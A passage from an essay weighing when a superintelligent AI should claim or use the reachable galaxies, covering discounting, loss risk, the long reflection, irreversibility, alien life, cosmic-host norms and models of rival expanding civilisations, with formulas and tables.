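A discount need not be constant, either. Someone who takes Mogensen's side might give extra weight to people living now and treat everyone after them equally. Distant galaxies would then keep some value, but the people given extra weight live here and lose nothing when a galaxy they could never visit goes unused. Impatience may also fade as technology improves. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggest in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) that a civilisation whose survival is secure has little reason to discount heavily, and that someone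 who can pause their own mind would experience a long wait as an instant. This would not help people who die before such a pause is possible.

### People who are alive today

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only the interests of people who already exist. It estimates that about 170,000 people die every day and that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If medicine developed by a superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, that average would rise to about 1,400 years. An AI that put off all use of resources while people debated the fate of the galaxies would let about 62 million people die each year. For anyone who gives priority to existing people, this complaint is by far the most serious.

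Helping people alive today doesn't require distant galaxies, however. People with 1,400 years to live will not reach Andromeda, and they need medicine, safety and comfort close to home. A swarm of solar collectors that captured a third of the Sun's output could give each of the 8 billion people now alive several hundred times the power that all of humanity uses today. A friendly AI could start on that straight away, without knowing what anyone wants done with the rest of the universe.

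Bostrom raised a possible exception in 2003. Extra money does less and less for a person who already has plenty, but future technology might turn matter into longer lives and greater mental powers without diminishing returns. Even a 1% chance of living to enjoy the supercluster could then be worth an enormous amount to someone alive now. Existing people would have a stake in distant resources, and a reason to want faster progress than someone concerned only with total welfare would choose. But crossing the supercluster and back would take at least 200 million years, and a person who could live that long could probably also live through a long debate. The urgent need is to stay alive at the start, which again depends on what happens near Earth.

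Discounting the future can favour either acting sooner or waiting. In 2026, Bostrom modelled when to launch a superintelligence that might kill everyone. If life afterwards would be longer but no better, discounting favours a longer delay, because the extra centuries count for less while the danger is immediate. If life would be much better, discounting can favour an earlier launch. Once a friendly AI exists, that danger has passed, so discounting mostly favours using the solar system soon.

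### Resources that nobody ever uses

A long enough wait could end with nothing left to use. The simplest model gives the holdings a constant yearly risk of loss, h. They survive T years with probability exp(−hT), so the expected share lost by waiting is

1 − exp(−hT).

Suppose h is one in a million and people deliberate for 100,000 years. Then hT is 0.1, and the expected loss is 9.5%. The wait pays only if it leads people to a use at least 10.5% better than the one they would have chosen at the start. These are the losses for other combinations:

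| Yearly risk of loss, h | Wait of 1,000 years | 100,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | nearly everything | nearly everything |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Nobody knows h, even to within several powers of ten. Tarsney uses the same formula for the chance that a benefit secured today still makes a difference later, and counts wars, cosmic accidents and the arrival of another civilisation among the events that could end that difference. Existing estimates are for humanity on one planet. The *Extinction risk and longtermism* essay describes how economists discount each year for the possibility that everyone is dead; the Stern Review on climate change used 0.1%. The astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity even odds of surviving the next century, and the published version of Tarsney's paper, *The epistemic challenge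 to longtermism*, converts this to about 0.69% a year. At that rate, a thousand-year wait would lose 99.9% of the expected value.

Such figures are poor guides to the risk for probes spread across billions of galaxies. A war or an asteroid on Earth would not destroy the probes, though it could leave nobody to send them orders. If each galaxy faced a separate risk, people would lose a predictable fraction of the galaxies, whereas a flaw shared by every probe could cause the loss of all of them at once. The expected loss is equal in both cases for the same h, but a cautious person would fear the shared flaw much more.

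The risk probably wouldn't stay constant either. Ćirković argued that civilisations which have not yet spread are more exposed to catastrophes of many kinds, so settling later is riskier as well as slower. If he is right, claiming space early reduces the danger this objection raises. A constant risk of one in 10,000 a year would leave almost nothing after 100,000 years, but if the risk started there and halved every thousand years, the total loss would never exceed about 13%.

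Cosmic expansion removes about one part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies each year. It is hard to be confident that h, the yearly risk that the AI loses its holdings before using them, is any smaller. If h is larger, it is a stronger reason to decide promptly than the shrinking of the reachable universe. But h would have to be much larger to rule out a few centuries of thought. At one in a million a year, 500 years of deliberation carries a 0.05% risk of losing the holdings.

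### Claiming some things while using others

The launch itself would hardly require people to choose between claiming resources and using them, although much of the objection assumes that they must. Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion plan needs six hours of collected sunlight, which is less than 0.1% of a year's supply. If the AI took only 1% of the swarm's power, it would collect the launch energy in 25 days, and people would keep the other 99%. Beren Millidge's *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) assumes much heavier craft, of around 50 tonnes and mostly shielding, and allows 100 to 1,000 per galaxy because so many would fail. Even so, trillions of launches would need only about 0.1% of the Sun's energy over a few thousand years.

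Launching probes would compete seriously with people's energy needs if the payload that has to stop at the destination is heavy. In Armstrong and Sandberg's worst case, a 500-tonne replicator with fusion-powered braking, each probe would weigh about 250 million tonnes at launch, and the launches would take all of the swarm's power for 11,400 years, leaving none for people living around the Sun. The AI could instead use a tenth of the power for 114,000 years. The delay would put only about 0.002% of the reachable galaxies out of reach as the universe expands, though rivals could increase the loss. Or the AI could aim at clusters of galaxies and spread out from there, which Armstrong and Sandberg think might cut the energy needed by a factor of a hundred or a thousand.

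People's comfort would also compete to some extent with building more collectors for power in the first few decades, while the swarm was still growing. This might delay the launch by a few years in a process that takes 31, which is trivial compared with the length of the journey. Some people may also object to losing Mercury.

After the probes arrive, the choice between holding and using is harder to avoid. Stored energy that is used early is not available later, but starlight escapes whether or not anyone collects it. A friendly AI could in principle let people live on that light while keeping the rest of the galaxy's matter in reserve, which would answer much of Bostrom's complaint about suns heating empty rooms. But once millions of people live around a star, nobody can decently decide that the galaxy should have stayed wild, or that its matter would do more good elsewhere. An AI that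 filled the galaxies with people to avoid waste would therefore have made the decision it was supposed to leave open.

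## The case for waiting, or for leaving space to others

Some critics think launching the probes would itself close off choices that people should keep open. Some of them want the AI to expand later, once it has better probes or people have thought harder about what they want. Others want it to expand very little or never. These two positions rest on mostly different arguments, because someone who wants to wait may still want every galaxy in the end.

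### Speed matters more than the starting date

A civilisation that waits may end up with more galaxies than one that hurries. Armstrong argued in 2013 that if we faced no other dangers, we should take our time, improve the probes and then go very fast. A probe takes billions of years to reach a distant galaxy. The time saved by a small gain in speed grows with the length of the trip, whereas a late start adds the same delay to every trip.

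Sandberg later wrote this trade-off as an inequality. A probe that leaves now at speed v₁ covers a distance L in a time L/v₁. A better probe that leaves after a delay d, at speed v₂, arrives after d + L/v₂. Waiting gets there sooner if

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d,

with L in light years, d in years and the speeds as fractions of light speed. The table gives the longest wait that each improvement would repay, ignoring the expansion of space:

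| Improvement in speed | Andromeda (2.5 million light years) | 50 million light years | 1 billion light years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80% of light speed | 1.9 million years | 38 million years | 750 million years |
| 80% to 99% | 600,000 years | 12 million years | 240 million years |
| 99% to 99.1% | 2,500 years | 51,000 years | 1 million years |

The expansion of the universe strengthens the argument for waiting to build faster probes, because faster probes can reach many more galaxies, while even a million-year delay puts very few out of reach. But probes already near light speed have little to gain. A probe at 99% of light speed takes only 10 million years longer than light to cross a billion light years, so a faster probe launched more than 10 million years later would still arrive after it.

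The inequality treats the two launches as alternatives, but Armstrong's readers pointed out that an AI could send slow probes now and faster ones later. If a launch takes only hours of the Sun's energy output, as Armstrong and Sandberg estimated, the AI would have enough energy for both. In that case, the argument gives a good reason not to rush, since a late start with better probes loses little, but it doesn't show that an early start does any harm.

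Readers also objected that matter close to home could supply the resources for the research. Armstrong had made an exception for the closest galaxies, but even Andromeda is too far away to help with research that takes less than a few million years. The stars of the Milky Way are much closer. Sandberg models a race between two groups to a destination 200 light years away. One has 80% of a solar system's resources, flies straight there at 83% of light speed and arrives in 240 years. The other can reach only 55% of light speed and would need 361 years. If it first settles nearby stars and pools their energy for a single trip, it can arrive in 214 years. To win, it must gather energy for between 7 and 40 years. The richer group could have done the same and kept its lead, so both have a reason to settle nearby stars at once and go far later.

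Rivals at home change the answer more. Suppose one group launches at 95% of light speed and another waits a million years to launch at 99%. The later probes overtake the earlier ones about 23.5 million light years out, and at Ord's average density only about 50 galaxies lie closer than that. The later group would therefore reach nearly all the galaxies first, unless the earlier group blocked its launch or copied the faster design. The earlier group could do either, because by then it would have held the territory around the later group's home for a million years. A friendly AI with no equal on Earth would not face this problem, but it would still have to allow for aliens, and how much it loses with each year of delay would depend on how common they are.

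### The long reflection

People might also want time to think. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposed that humanity should first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a low level, then reflect at length on what it wants, and only afterwards take steps that would permanently determine its future. He called the middle stage the long reflection. The philosopher William MacAskill had already described it in interviews collected in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020). In one, he imagined perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years while doing almost nothing to move to the stars. In another, he suggested a million years.

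MacAskill's main reason for waiting was the record of moral error. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he thought slavery was justified. MacAskill expected that people today are making mistakes just as bad. He wanted AI to supply arguments while people kept the final judgement, and thought it reckless to tell an AI simply to work out what is right and do it. If people never agreed, he suggested, they could divide the universe and trade. He guessed that each person would get a thousand galaxies, but Ord's count of the reachable galaxies gives about two each.

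Ten thousand years of debate would put about two millionths of the reachable galaxies out of reach, counting only losses to cosmic expansion. AI might also make the debate much shorter. *For A Deep Reflection* (2026) suggests that AI-assisted thinking could at some point achieve more in a few years than people could in 1,000. It warns that even a subtle error could ruin the result. Suppose that a galaxy holds 10²⁰ people whose lives are barely worth living, each with a welfare of 1. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare, so it scores the galaxy at 10²⁰. A critical-level theory subtracts a threshold from each person's welfare before adding, so with a threshold of 2 it scores the same galaxy at −10²⁰.

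That is a powerful reason not to fill a galaxy in a hurry. It is a weaker reason not to claim one, since an AI that had only claimed the galaxy could still act on either theory. A commenter on the essay reaches a similar position for different reasons. The commenter supports moral reflection alongside expansion but opposes reflection that delays expansion by much, because long chains of reasoning go wrong when nobody tests them against the world, and because people might die out while still thinking.

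Hanson attacked the idea of a long reflection in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021). He argued that small everyday choices add up, within a few decades, to changes that are impractical to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that merely prevented nuclear war, whereas Ord had hoped to manage the dangers with a bare minimum of binding international rules. Hanson also feared that people raised in a static world of debate would come to think it ideal, and that a small group could keep the reflection going forever if ending it required a strong consensus.

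In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion of Hanson's criticism, one reader proposed allowing changes that are extremely hard to reverse and forbidding only those that are impossible to reverse even in principle. Hanson replied that choices differ in how much it would take to reverse them, and that apart from total extinction it isn't clear that any choice is irreversible. Another reader thought waiting followed from Bostrom's view that safety matters far more than speed. This reader argued that if acting for ever on the values of 2025 could be a catastrophe by the standards of later generations, a sufficiently wise society would be prepared to wait millennia.

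Hanson's objection is strong against freezing society, but a ban on launching probes would be much narrower and would let life in the solar system keep changing as fast as people liked. Somebody would have to enforce the ban. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi names three things that could in principle stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. A friendly AI with no equal on Earth could probably enforce the ban by itself.

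Hanson's worry about endless debate applies to the claim-first strategy too. An AI ordered to hold the galaxies until people agree might hold them for ever. *The Long (Self-)Correction* criticises the idea of a long reflection for implying that humans mainly need to think more, when they may be unsafe guides for a powerful AI in other ways. Changing when the AI launches wouldn't fix those other problems.

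### Whether a launch can be undone

An early launch is compatible with reflection unless it is irreversible, as the philosopher Caleb Peppiatt thinks it is. In *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), he surveys the ways in which activity in space could cause suffering on an astronomical scale. He argues that people should not start any "effectively irreversible processes" until someone has demonstrated robust safeguards against such suffering. His examples include sending microbes to seed distant star systems, founding colonies that can expand by themselves, and releasing self-replicating probes. He treats settlement within the solar system differently because people may be able to govern it more reliably.

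A probe in flight is easier to recall than a colony, since later orders can overtake it. The launch is therefore reversible to the extent that the probe obeys, and a sceptic would want its obedience demonstrated first. Waiting also has irreversible effects, because galaxies that move out of reach during the debate are lost permanently, and those that rivals take may be too.

There is a further worry about what might grow from the probes. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that the first interstellar settlements could begin an expansion that nobody controls, and that governance may have to be in place before it starts. Some disasters might spread from one star system to a whole galaxy. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything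 it reached. If n independent systems each have a yearly chance p of starting such a disaster, the chance that at least one does so within t years is about

1 − exp(−npt).

If each of 100 billion systems has a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of starting a disaster that could destroy a galactic civilisation, the chance of at least one such disaster reaches 63% after ten years. This assumes that such a disaster is physically possible, which nobody knows. JordanStone's own estimate of the probability that such dangers are real varies between 20% and 70%.

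A comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* replies that probes flying apart at close to light speed could put some of civilisation permanently beyond the reach of any disaster. This depends on cosmic expansion, which carries distant regions out of contact with each other. In a static universe, a disaster spreading at light speed would eventually catch anything slower. Expansion protects distant galaxies, but not the galaxy where the disaster begins.

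In *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, JordanStone (2026) considers another option, in which people expand only to gather resources and allow no independent powers beyond the home system, so that nobody out there could start a disaster. A probe that holds and waits fits this description well. However, all its copies would have to stay obedient, and JordanStone lists self-replicating spacecraft that turn hostile among the dangers.

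### What people cannot postpone

Shulman argued that a civilisation can expand first and pursue its values afterwards. Buhler replied that people who care about suffering can't postpone everything, because they have to think about conflict with other agents before meeting them, prevent suffering in whatever software the expansion uses, and protect their values against corruption from early on. Buhler had in mind civilisations that mean to fill space with happy lives, and a probe ordered only to hold and wait is a simpler case.

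Such a probe would still need rules for meeting alien civilisations, because it might have to decide whether to share, retreat or fight long before it could consult anyone. But people could send it better rules after launch, so the first ones could be provisional. Our own probes would also need rules for dealing with each other. Sandberg warns that nobody can enforce coordination over large distances, and that bad ground rules, or none at all, could lead to major waste once the parties lose contact.

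The worry that the software might suffer is harder to answer. A machine that can cross between galaxies and build an industry needs sophisticated control systems, and nobody can yet say with confidence which such systems could suffer. Holding a galaxy takes far less computing than running a populated one, but the probes copy themselves, and Sandberg puts the number of stars in the reachable universe at around 10²². If every star had a controller that suffered even slightly, the total would be enormous and no later order could undo it, so this question does have to be addressed before launch. Keeping one station in each galaxy would cut the number of controllers by a factor of about half a trillion, but would make the AI's claim somewhat less secure.

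Corrupted values are less dangerous in a probe that has no instructions to create minds. Buhler worried about near misses, in which a system with almost humane values produces something horrible. A small error in the instructions for creating a happy civilisation could do that, but a similar error in a probe told only to guard a galaxy and wait would more likely lose the galaxy or leave it idle. The danger returns if someone hostile takes over the probe, because they would then control the resources it was guarding. The probe therefore needs protection against takeover from the start.

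Buhler added that some people mind causing suffering more than failing to prevent it. For them, a holding probe is still a risk they chose to create, even if it never harms anyone by itself. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, made a related criticism of keeping options open for later generations. He argued that if wise and careful people end up in charge, they will probably avoid the worst outcomes anyway. He expected most future suffering to come from cases in which events pass a point of no return and compassionate people never get control.

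### Life on other worlds

People who would leave space alone often start with the possible harm to whoever might live there. Probes could damage a young biosphere, take resources its inhabitants would later need, or prevent life from arising at all.

The probes would probably find few civilisations at an early stage. Even at 5% of light speed, a craft could cross the Milky Way in about 2 million years, whereas life on Earth took some 4 billion years to produce a technological species. An expansion that fast would reach very few planets in the short period between the first tools and the first starships. It would reach many more with simple life, if simple life is common, and some where life had not yet begun. Most of the harm would therefore fall on civilisations that would have appeared later. People disagree about whether anyone is wronged when a civilisation never comes to exist, but even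 if no one is, a universe with only one history might be poorer.

Supporters of claiming first can reply that the AI could leave living systems alone and take the barren ones around them. It could protect every system with any life at all, or only those with complex organisms. Even if it spared one star in ten as a precaution, it would still have the other nine tenths. But life might later begin around a star that looks barren today. Dismantling all the lifeless systems straight away to store their fuel would rule that out, while letting the stars burn would keep the possibility open but lose some of the fuel. An AI that was serious about protecting future life would therefore have to store less fuel than Diffractor's plan requires.

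The charge of colonialism goes beyond physical harm. European empires often justified taking land by saying that nobody was using it properly, and a plan to hold every galaxy in trust for one species sounds uncomfortably similar. A civilisation that grew up inside a protected system would discover that strangers had taken everything around it before it existed. The AI could instead reserve a whole galaxy for each civilisation. With some 20 billion galaxies within reach, it could do this for a million civilisations and keep more than 99.99% of the total. But people on Earth, or their AI, would still have decided how much everyone else should get.

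Humans also have a selfish reason to care how an AI treats alien civilisations. An AI that would sweep aside weaker minds because they are weak may not be safe for humans, who would also be weaker than it.

Some critics also dislike it when enthusiasts say that "we" will settle the stars, as though speaking for everyone. *We the Living* (Ćirković, 2026) defends the word as referring to humankind as a species. That seems fair as a point about language, but it doesn't establish who may commit the species to a launch.

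### Norms older than humanity

Humanity may be a newcomer in a universe that already has rules. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) uses "cosmic host" to mean any beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be very old civilisations or superintelligences, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, mainly because the universe may be infinite or immensely large, or because we may be living in a simulation. Its members might share norms, which they could have reached through contact or by predicting one another's choices.

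Bostrom gives both prudential and moral reasons to respect such norms. The host might treat us according to how we behave. Older minds may also know more about morality, as they presumably do about most things. And a guest normally follows the rules of the house, even odd ones. He would therefore like any superintelligence we build to be a "good cosmic citizen" that cooperates with others and doesn't insist on having its own way. The norms might let it use a share of resources for its own purposes, but he says we shouldn't choose the share ourselves and insist on it.

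People might lose little of what they care about by leaving most of the universe to others. Bostrom observes that most of us would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred, which suggests that we value the first galaxy far more than the hundredth. Someone who values every additional happy life equally would not accept this argument.

*What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) sets out five assumptions on which the idea of a cosmic host depends. Advanced civilisations must be rational in some sense we can reason about, at least some of them must be able to coordinate over huge distances, and they must have stable preferences about the cosmos at large. Those preferences must give us reasons to act, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each assumption had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true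 would be about 17%. The essay calls humility sensible but "practically weak", because nobody can follow norms without knowing what they are. It also points out that a rule which holds only because a stronger party can easily impose it is domination rather than a norm, so people might have to obey it but would have less moral reason to.

A claim-first AI could follow one norm the essay suggests, which is to leave moons with life on them uncontaminated and uncolonised. But the host might still object to the act of claiming, however gently the AI did it. Bostrom's suggestions support both waiting and claiming. He thinks delays in harvesting resources probably matter little to the host, so its wishes give us no reason to rush. But he also mentions keeping open the option to use resources until we can learn what the host wants. In an earlier manuscript, he listed securing resources, and later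 placing them under cosmic norms, among the ways we might contribute. On that reading, a newcomer could claim a galaxy respectfully as long as it was ready to hand it over.

### If others don't hold back

Opinions about space could change a great deal after long thought. JordanStone compares the stars to Antarctica, which people once expected to mine and divide up but now value mostly for science and wildlife. A wiser humanity might want to preserve the galaxies in the same way. An AI that had never launched would not have gone against that wish.

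But restraint leaves a galaxy untouched only if nobody else wants it. JordanStone concedes that if aliens exist, many cautious strategies become less viable, because a civilisation that stays small may have no influence over what happens elsewhere. The 2026 essay on the cosmic host also cites Armstrong and Sandberg's argument that even if a civilisation broadly agrees not to expand, a splinter group could launch once doing so took few enough resources. If the ones who hold back are those who care about alien life, they leave its fate to people who don't care about it.

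People who want the galaxies left wild may therefore have a reason to send probes as wardens. A warden could sit on one barren rock in each galaxy, leave all the stars burning, and do nothing unless someone arrived. If someone did, it would need a way to decide whether to warn them, bargain or fight. Wardens are also self-replicating probes, so Peppiatt's position would rule them out until their makers had demonstrated the safeguards he asks for. Anyone who agrees with him has to accept that others may take the galaxies first, and how bad that would be depends on what those others would do with the galaxies.

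## How much delay costs if other civilisations are expanding

If cosmic expansion is the only thing putting galaxies out of reach, each year of waiting loses about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. Rival civilisations would increase that loss, because they would keep spreading while we waited. The size of the increase depends mainly on how far away they are, and nobody has ever detected one.

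### A rule of thumb

Suppose that the nearest expanding civilisation is D light years away and sets off at about the same time as we do, and that both frontiers advance at a fraction f of light speed. They meet halfway, at D/2. If we start t years late, the rival has already covered ft light years, which leaves D − ft for the two sides to split. Our half is now (D − ft)/2, so the border has moved towards us by ft/2. With similar rivals on every side, our territory is roughly a sphere, and its volume goes as the cube of its radius. The share we lose is therefore

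1 − (1 − ft/D)³ ≈ 3ft/D,

as long as ft is much smaller than D. This is Ord's rule of thumb for the cost of delay. For frontiers moving at close to light speed, it gives these losses:

| Delay | No rivals | Rivals 1 billion light years apart | Rivals 100 million light years apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 330 million | 1 in 33 million |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
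| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.3% | 3% |

If rival civilisations are a billion light years apart, delay loses us about 15 times as large a share of the territory we could claim as it would in an empty universe. For a single year's delay to lose us a millionth of that territory, civilisations would have to be about 3 million light years apart, a little more than the distance to Andromeda.

These are shares of what we could have had, and rivals shrink that total enormously. If they confine us to a sphere with a radius of 500 million light years, we could have about 470,000 galaxies at Ord's average density, compared with some 17.5 billion in the whole reachable universe. A year's delay would lose us about 1/700 of a galaxy, compared with three galaxies in an empty universe. So rivals raise the proportion we lose by waiting but reduce the number of galaxies we lose, because they would take most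 of the galaxies even if we didn't wait.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes equal speeds. If they differ, the same steps give a loss of 3ft/D, where f is the rival's speed, because the loss depends on how far the rival travels while we wait. Our own speed affects how much territory we would get with no delay.

The formula also assumes similar starting dates. A rival that set off T years before us is in effect fT light years closer, so D becomes D − fT. With D at a billion light years and a rival moving at nearly light speed, a head start of 500 million years would cut our territory to an eighth. Each further year of delay would then lose us one part in 170 million of what remained, twice the earlier share.

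Real rivals would not be evenly spaced either. If civilisations are scattered at random, with an average volume of D³ per civilisation, the loss from a short delay is about 4.4ft/D, and the table's figures are too low by about a third. Galaxies also cluster, and the universe looks smooth only on scales above about 250 million light years, so the figures in the right-hand column are rougher than those in the middle one.

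The expansion of space slows both frontiers equally in comoving distance, so they still meet halfway if they meet at all. Two civilisations more than about 33 billion light years apart never would. The rule also assumes that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it permanently, and that we gain no speed by using the delay to improve our probes.

### Bubbles in an empty universe

Estimates of D come from models of how often expanding civilisations appear. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2015) borrows the mathematics of a phase transition, in which bubbles of a new state form at random and grow until they fill the space. In Olson's model, the bubbles are civilisations. They appear at random places, at a rate that can change over cosmic time, and each expands at a constant speed until it runs into another. The fraction of space still empty at any moment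 is exp(−N), where N is the average number of civilisations that would have reached a given point by then if none blocked another.

A short argument links the rate to the spacing. Let λ be the number of expanding civilisations that appear per cubic light year per year. A frontier crosses a distance D in D/f years. If D is the typical spacing, a region of volume D³ should produce about one civilisation in that time, so λ × D³ × D/f ≈ 1, and

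D ≈ (f/λ)^(1/4).

Because of the fourth root, errors in λ have a much smaller effect on D. If our guess at λ is too low by a factor of 10,000, our estimate of the spacing is too high by a factor of only ten. The formula is a rough guide because it ignores cosmic expansion and assumes a steady rate.

Olson treated the frontier as a smooth sphere, although the machines would hop between galaxies. He later tested this simplification on a simulated map of 44,215 galaxies, allowing no hop longer than 60 million light years, and found that the route to a galaxy was on average only about 1% longer than the straight line. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of how astronomers might detect alien technology, puts the distance to Olson's bubbles at around a billion light years.

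### Hard steps and an early start

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tries to estimate how far apart expanding civilisations are from facts about ourselves. It calls civilisations "grabby" if they expand and visibly change their territory. Its model has only three unknowns: how often such civilisations appear, how fast they expand, and how steeply their numbers rise with time.

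The third comes from the idea that life had to pass several "hard steps" on its way to us, each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of passing n such steps within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance. On the rare planets where every step succeeds, the steps tend to be spread evenly over the available time, so the number of steps can be estimated from the length of a gap. Earth probably has about 1.1 billion years left for complex life, and life appeared perhaps 0.4 billion years after the planet became habitable. In a window of 5.4 billion years, the 1.1-billion-year gap suggests about four steps and the 0.4-billion-year gap about twelve. Hanson and his co-authors take six as a middle value.

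Humanity seems to have appeared surprisingly early. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand. If their planets can support advanced life, nearly all of it should appear long after today. Hanson and his co-authors suggest that there is a deadline because grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe and stop newcomers from arising in their territory. Any civilisation that finds itself in empty space must therefore have arisen before that deadline.

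"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates how often grabby (expanding) civilisations appear by assuming that our date is a typical one for such a civilisation to start. It estimates their expansion speed from the fact that we see none in the sky. Slow expanders would be visible as patches much wider than the Moon, while fast ones arrive soon after their light does, so few observers see them before they arrive. Speeds below about a third of light speed therefore fit badly with what we see. The paper estimates that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe, that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we would meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

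At the galaxy density they use, those territories correspond to a spacing of about 0.4 to 2.5 billion light years. By the rule of thumb, a year's delay would lose between one part in 130 million and one part in 830 million.

The argument depends heavily on the hard steps, which are disputed. If long-lived red stars turn out to be poorly suited to advanced life, our early date needs less explaining. Our date could also count against the model. In a universe full of grabby civilisations, most observers might live inside one, long after our time, which would make it surprising to find ourselves early and outside. Hanson and his co-authors avoid this problem by comparing us only with civilisations at a similar stage, but it's not obvious that this is the right comparison.

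### Dropping the hard steps

Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, notes that Mills and colleagues challenged the hard-steps idea in 2025, and builds a model without it. In this model, expanders appear at a constant rate in every galaxy after some starting date, and spread at a constant speed. Kipping's main version starts 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, because Earth took about that long to produce us.

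Expanding civilisations could fill the universe even if very few galaxies produced them. At a tenth of light speed, half of the universe would be full today if one galaxy in a million had ever produced such a civilisation. At close to light speed, one in a billion would be enough. The empty fraction falls exponentially with the rate at which these civilisations appear, so a tenfold higher rate would reduce it from 50% to 0.1%.

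With Kipping's density of galaxies, one expander per million galaxies means a spacing of about 1.5 billion light years, and one per billion means about 15 billion. If fast expanders had been appearing steadily for 9 billion years at an average spacing of one billion light years, they would have overrun practically everything by now, including us. Fast rivals can be that close together only if nearly all of them are recent, which would happen if their rate of appearance rose steeply with time, as it would with the hard steps. Without such a rise, fast rivals should be many billions of light years apart. A wider spacing reduces the loss from delay, but some of those rivals would have head starts of billions of years, which increases it.

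### The chance that nobody else is in reach

All these models assume that expanding civilisations exist. Ord thinks it more likely that we are alone in the part of the universe we can affect, and the case for this rests on how little anyone knows about the origin of life. In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, Olson and Ord (2021) suggest that, before any evidence is considered, civilisations at our stage might appear at a rate of anywhere from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰ per billion years in each cube a billion light years across, with every power of ten equally plausible. They add that even this range may be too narrow.

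Only the top 16 or so of those 110 powers of ten would put even one civilisation close enough to compete with us over the past 10 billion years. On that starting view, the chance that we have no rivals is about 85%. In 2018 Sandberg, Ord and Eric Drexler had made a related point about the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations by multiplying a string of factors. Carrying the uncertainty in each factor through the calculation can give a large average number of civilisations and still leave a substantial chance that there are no others.

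Our own existence is evidence too, but philosophers disagree about how to use it. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), we reason as if we were drawn at random from all possible observers, which favours theories on which more observers find themselves in our situation. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we reason as if we were drawn at random from only the observers who actually exist, within some chosen group, which favours theories on which our situation is typical of that group.

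The self-indication assumption (SIA) makes it very unlikely that we are alone. It raises the estimated rate at which expanding civilisations appear until they leave little empty space for newcomers like us. In Kipping's model, the universe that SIA favours is about 63% full. Olson and Ord show that SIA also favours slow expansion, since slow expanders leave more room. It multiplies the prior probability of each expansion speed v by 1/v³, so someone who initially thought a tenth and nine tenths of light speed equally likely would end up 99.9% sure of the lower speed. The same reasoning makes our own expansion less likely, because it divides the prior probability of each value of q, the chance that a civilisation like ours ever expands, by q.

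If a survey were certain to detect every expanding civilisation whose light has reached us, and it found none, that result would cancel the shift in speed but leave q unchanged. Nobody knows how close existing surveys come to that certainty.

In Olson and Ord's model, the share of the reachable universe lost with each year of delay depends on the product λf³, so many slow rivals can reduce our share as much as a few fast ones. Conveniently, before any survey, SIA constrains this product much more tightly than λ or f separately. A rough calculation from their figures gives a loss of around one part in a billion a year.

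SSA's answer is less settled because it depends on the choice of comparison group and on whether planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life. If they can, our early date is atypical unless something prevents later civilisations from arising, so SSA points towards expanding rivals. If they can't, our date is ordinary and SSA leaves a good chance that we are alone. Olson's *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) criticises SSA for needing a model of the extreme future, where models are least reliable, when SIA does not. But it adds that SIA's answer depends so little on the details that this may itself be a reason for suspicion, since a reasoner using SIA could become confident about the rate to within a few powers of ten by reasoning alone.

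Two ways of averaging over these possibilities give very different results. Suppose there is a 10% chance that we are alone and a 90% chance of rivals a billion light years apart. Averaging the share lost per year of delay in the two cases gives about one part in 370 million. But someone who values galaxies in proportion to their number should average the number of galaxies instead, and almost all of those at stake are in the case where we are alone. The expected loss is then about 0.3 galaxies a year out of an expected 1.75 billion, which is close to the share lost with no rivals. Such a person should plan mostly as if we were alone, even while thinking it improbable.

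This changes if we see ourselves as deciding for every civilisation in our position. In a crowded universe each one has less to lose, but correspondingly more of them make the same choice. The two effects roughly cancel, so the average of the shares becomes the better guide.

### If a rival came into view

Astronomers might one day see an expanding civilisation. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, asked how much of the universe would be left for us. In his scenario, light from the rival's very first moments of expansion reaches us just as we are ready to set off, and both sides travel at the same speed. The table applies his formula to a rival 3 billion light years away, with Ord's density of galaxies:

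| Speed of both sides | Galaxies we could reach without the rival | Galaxies left to us | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of light speed | 470 million | 260 million | 55% |
| 60% | 3.8 billion | 1 billion | 27% |
| 90% | 12.8 billion | 820 million | 6% |
| 99% | 17 billion | 110 million | 0.6% |

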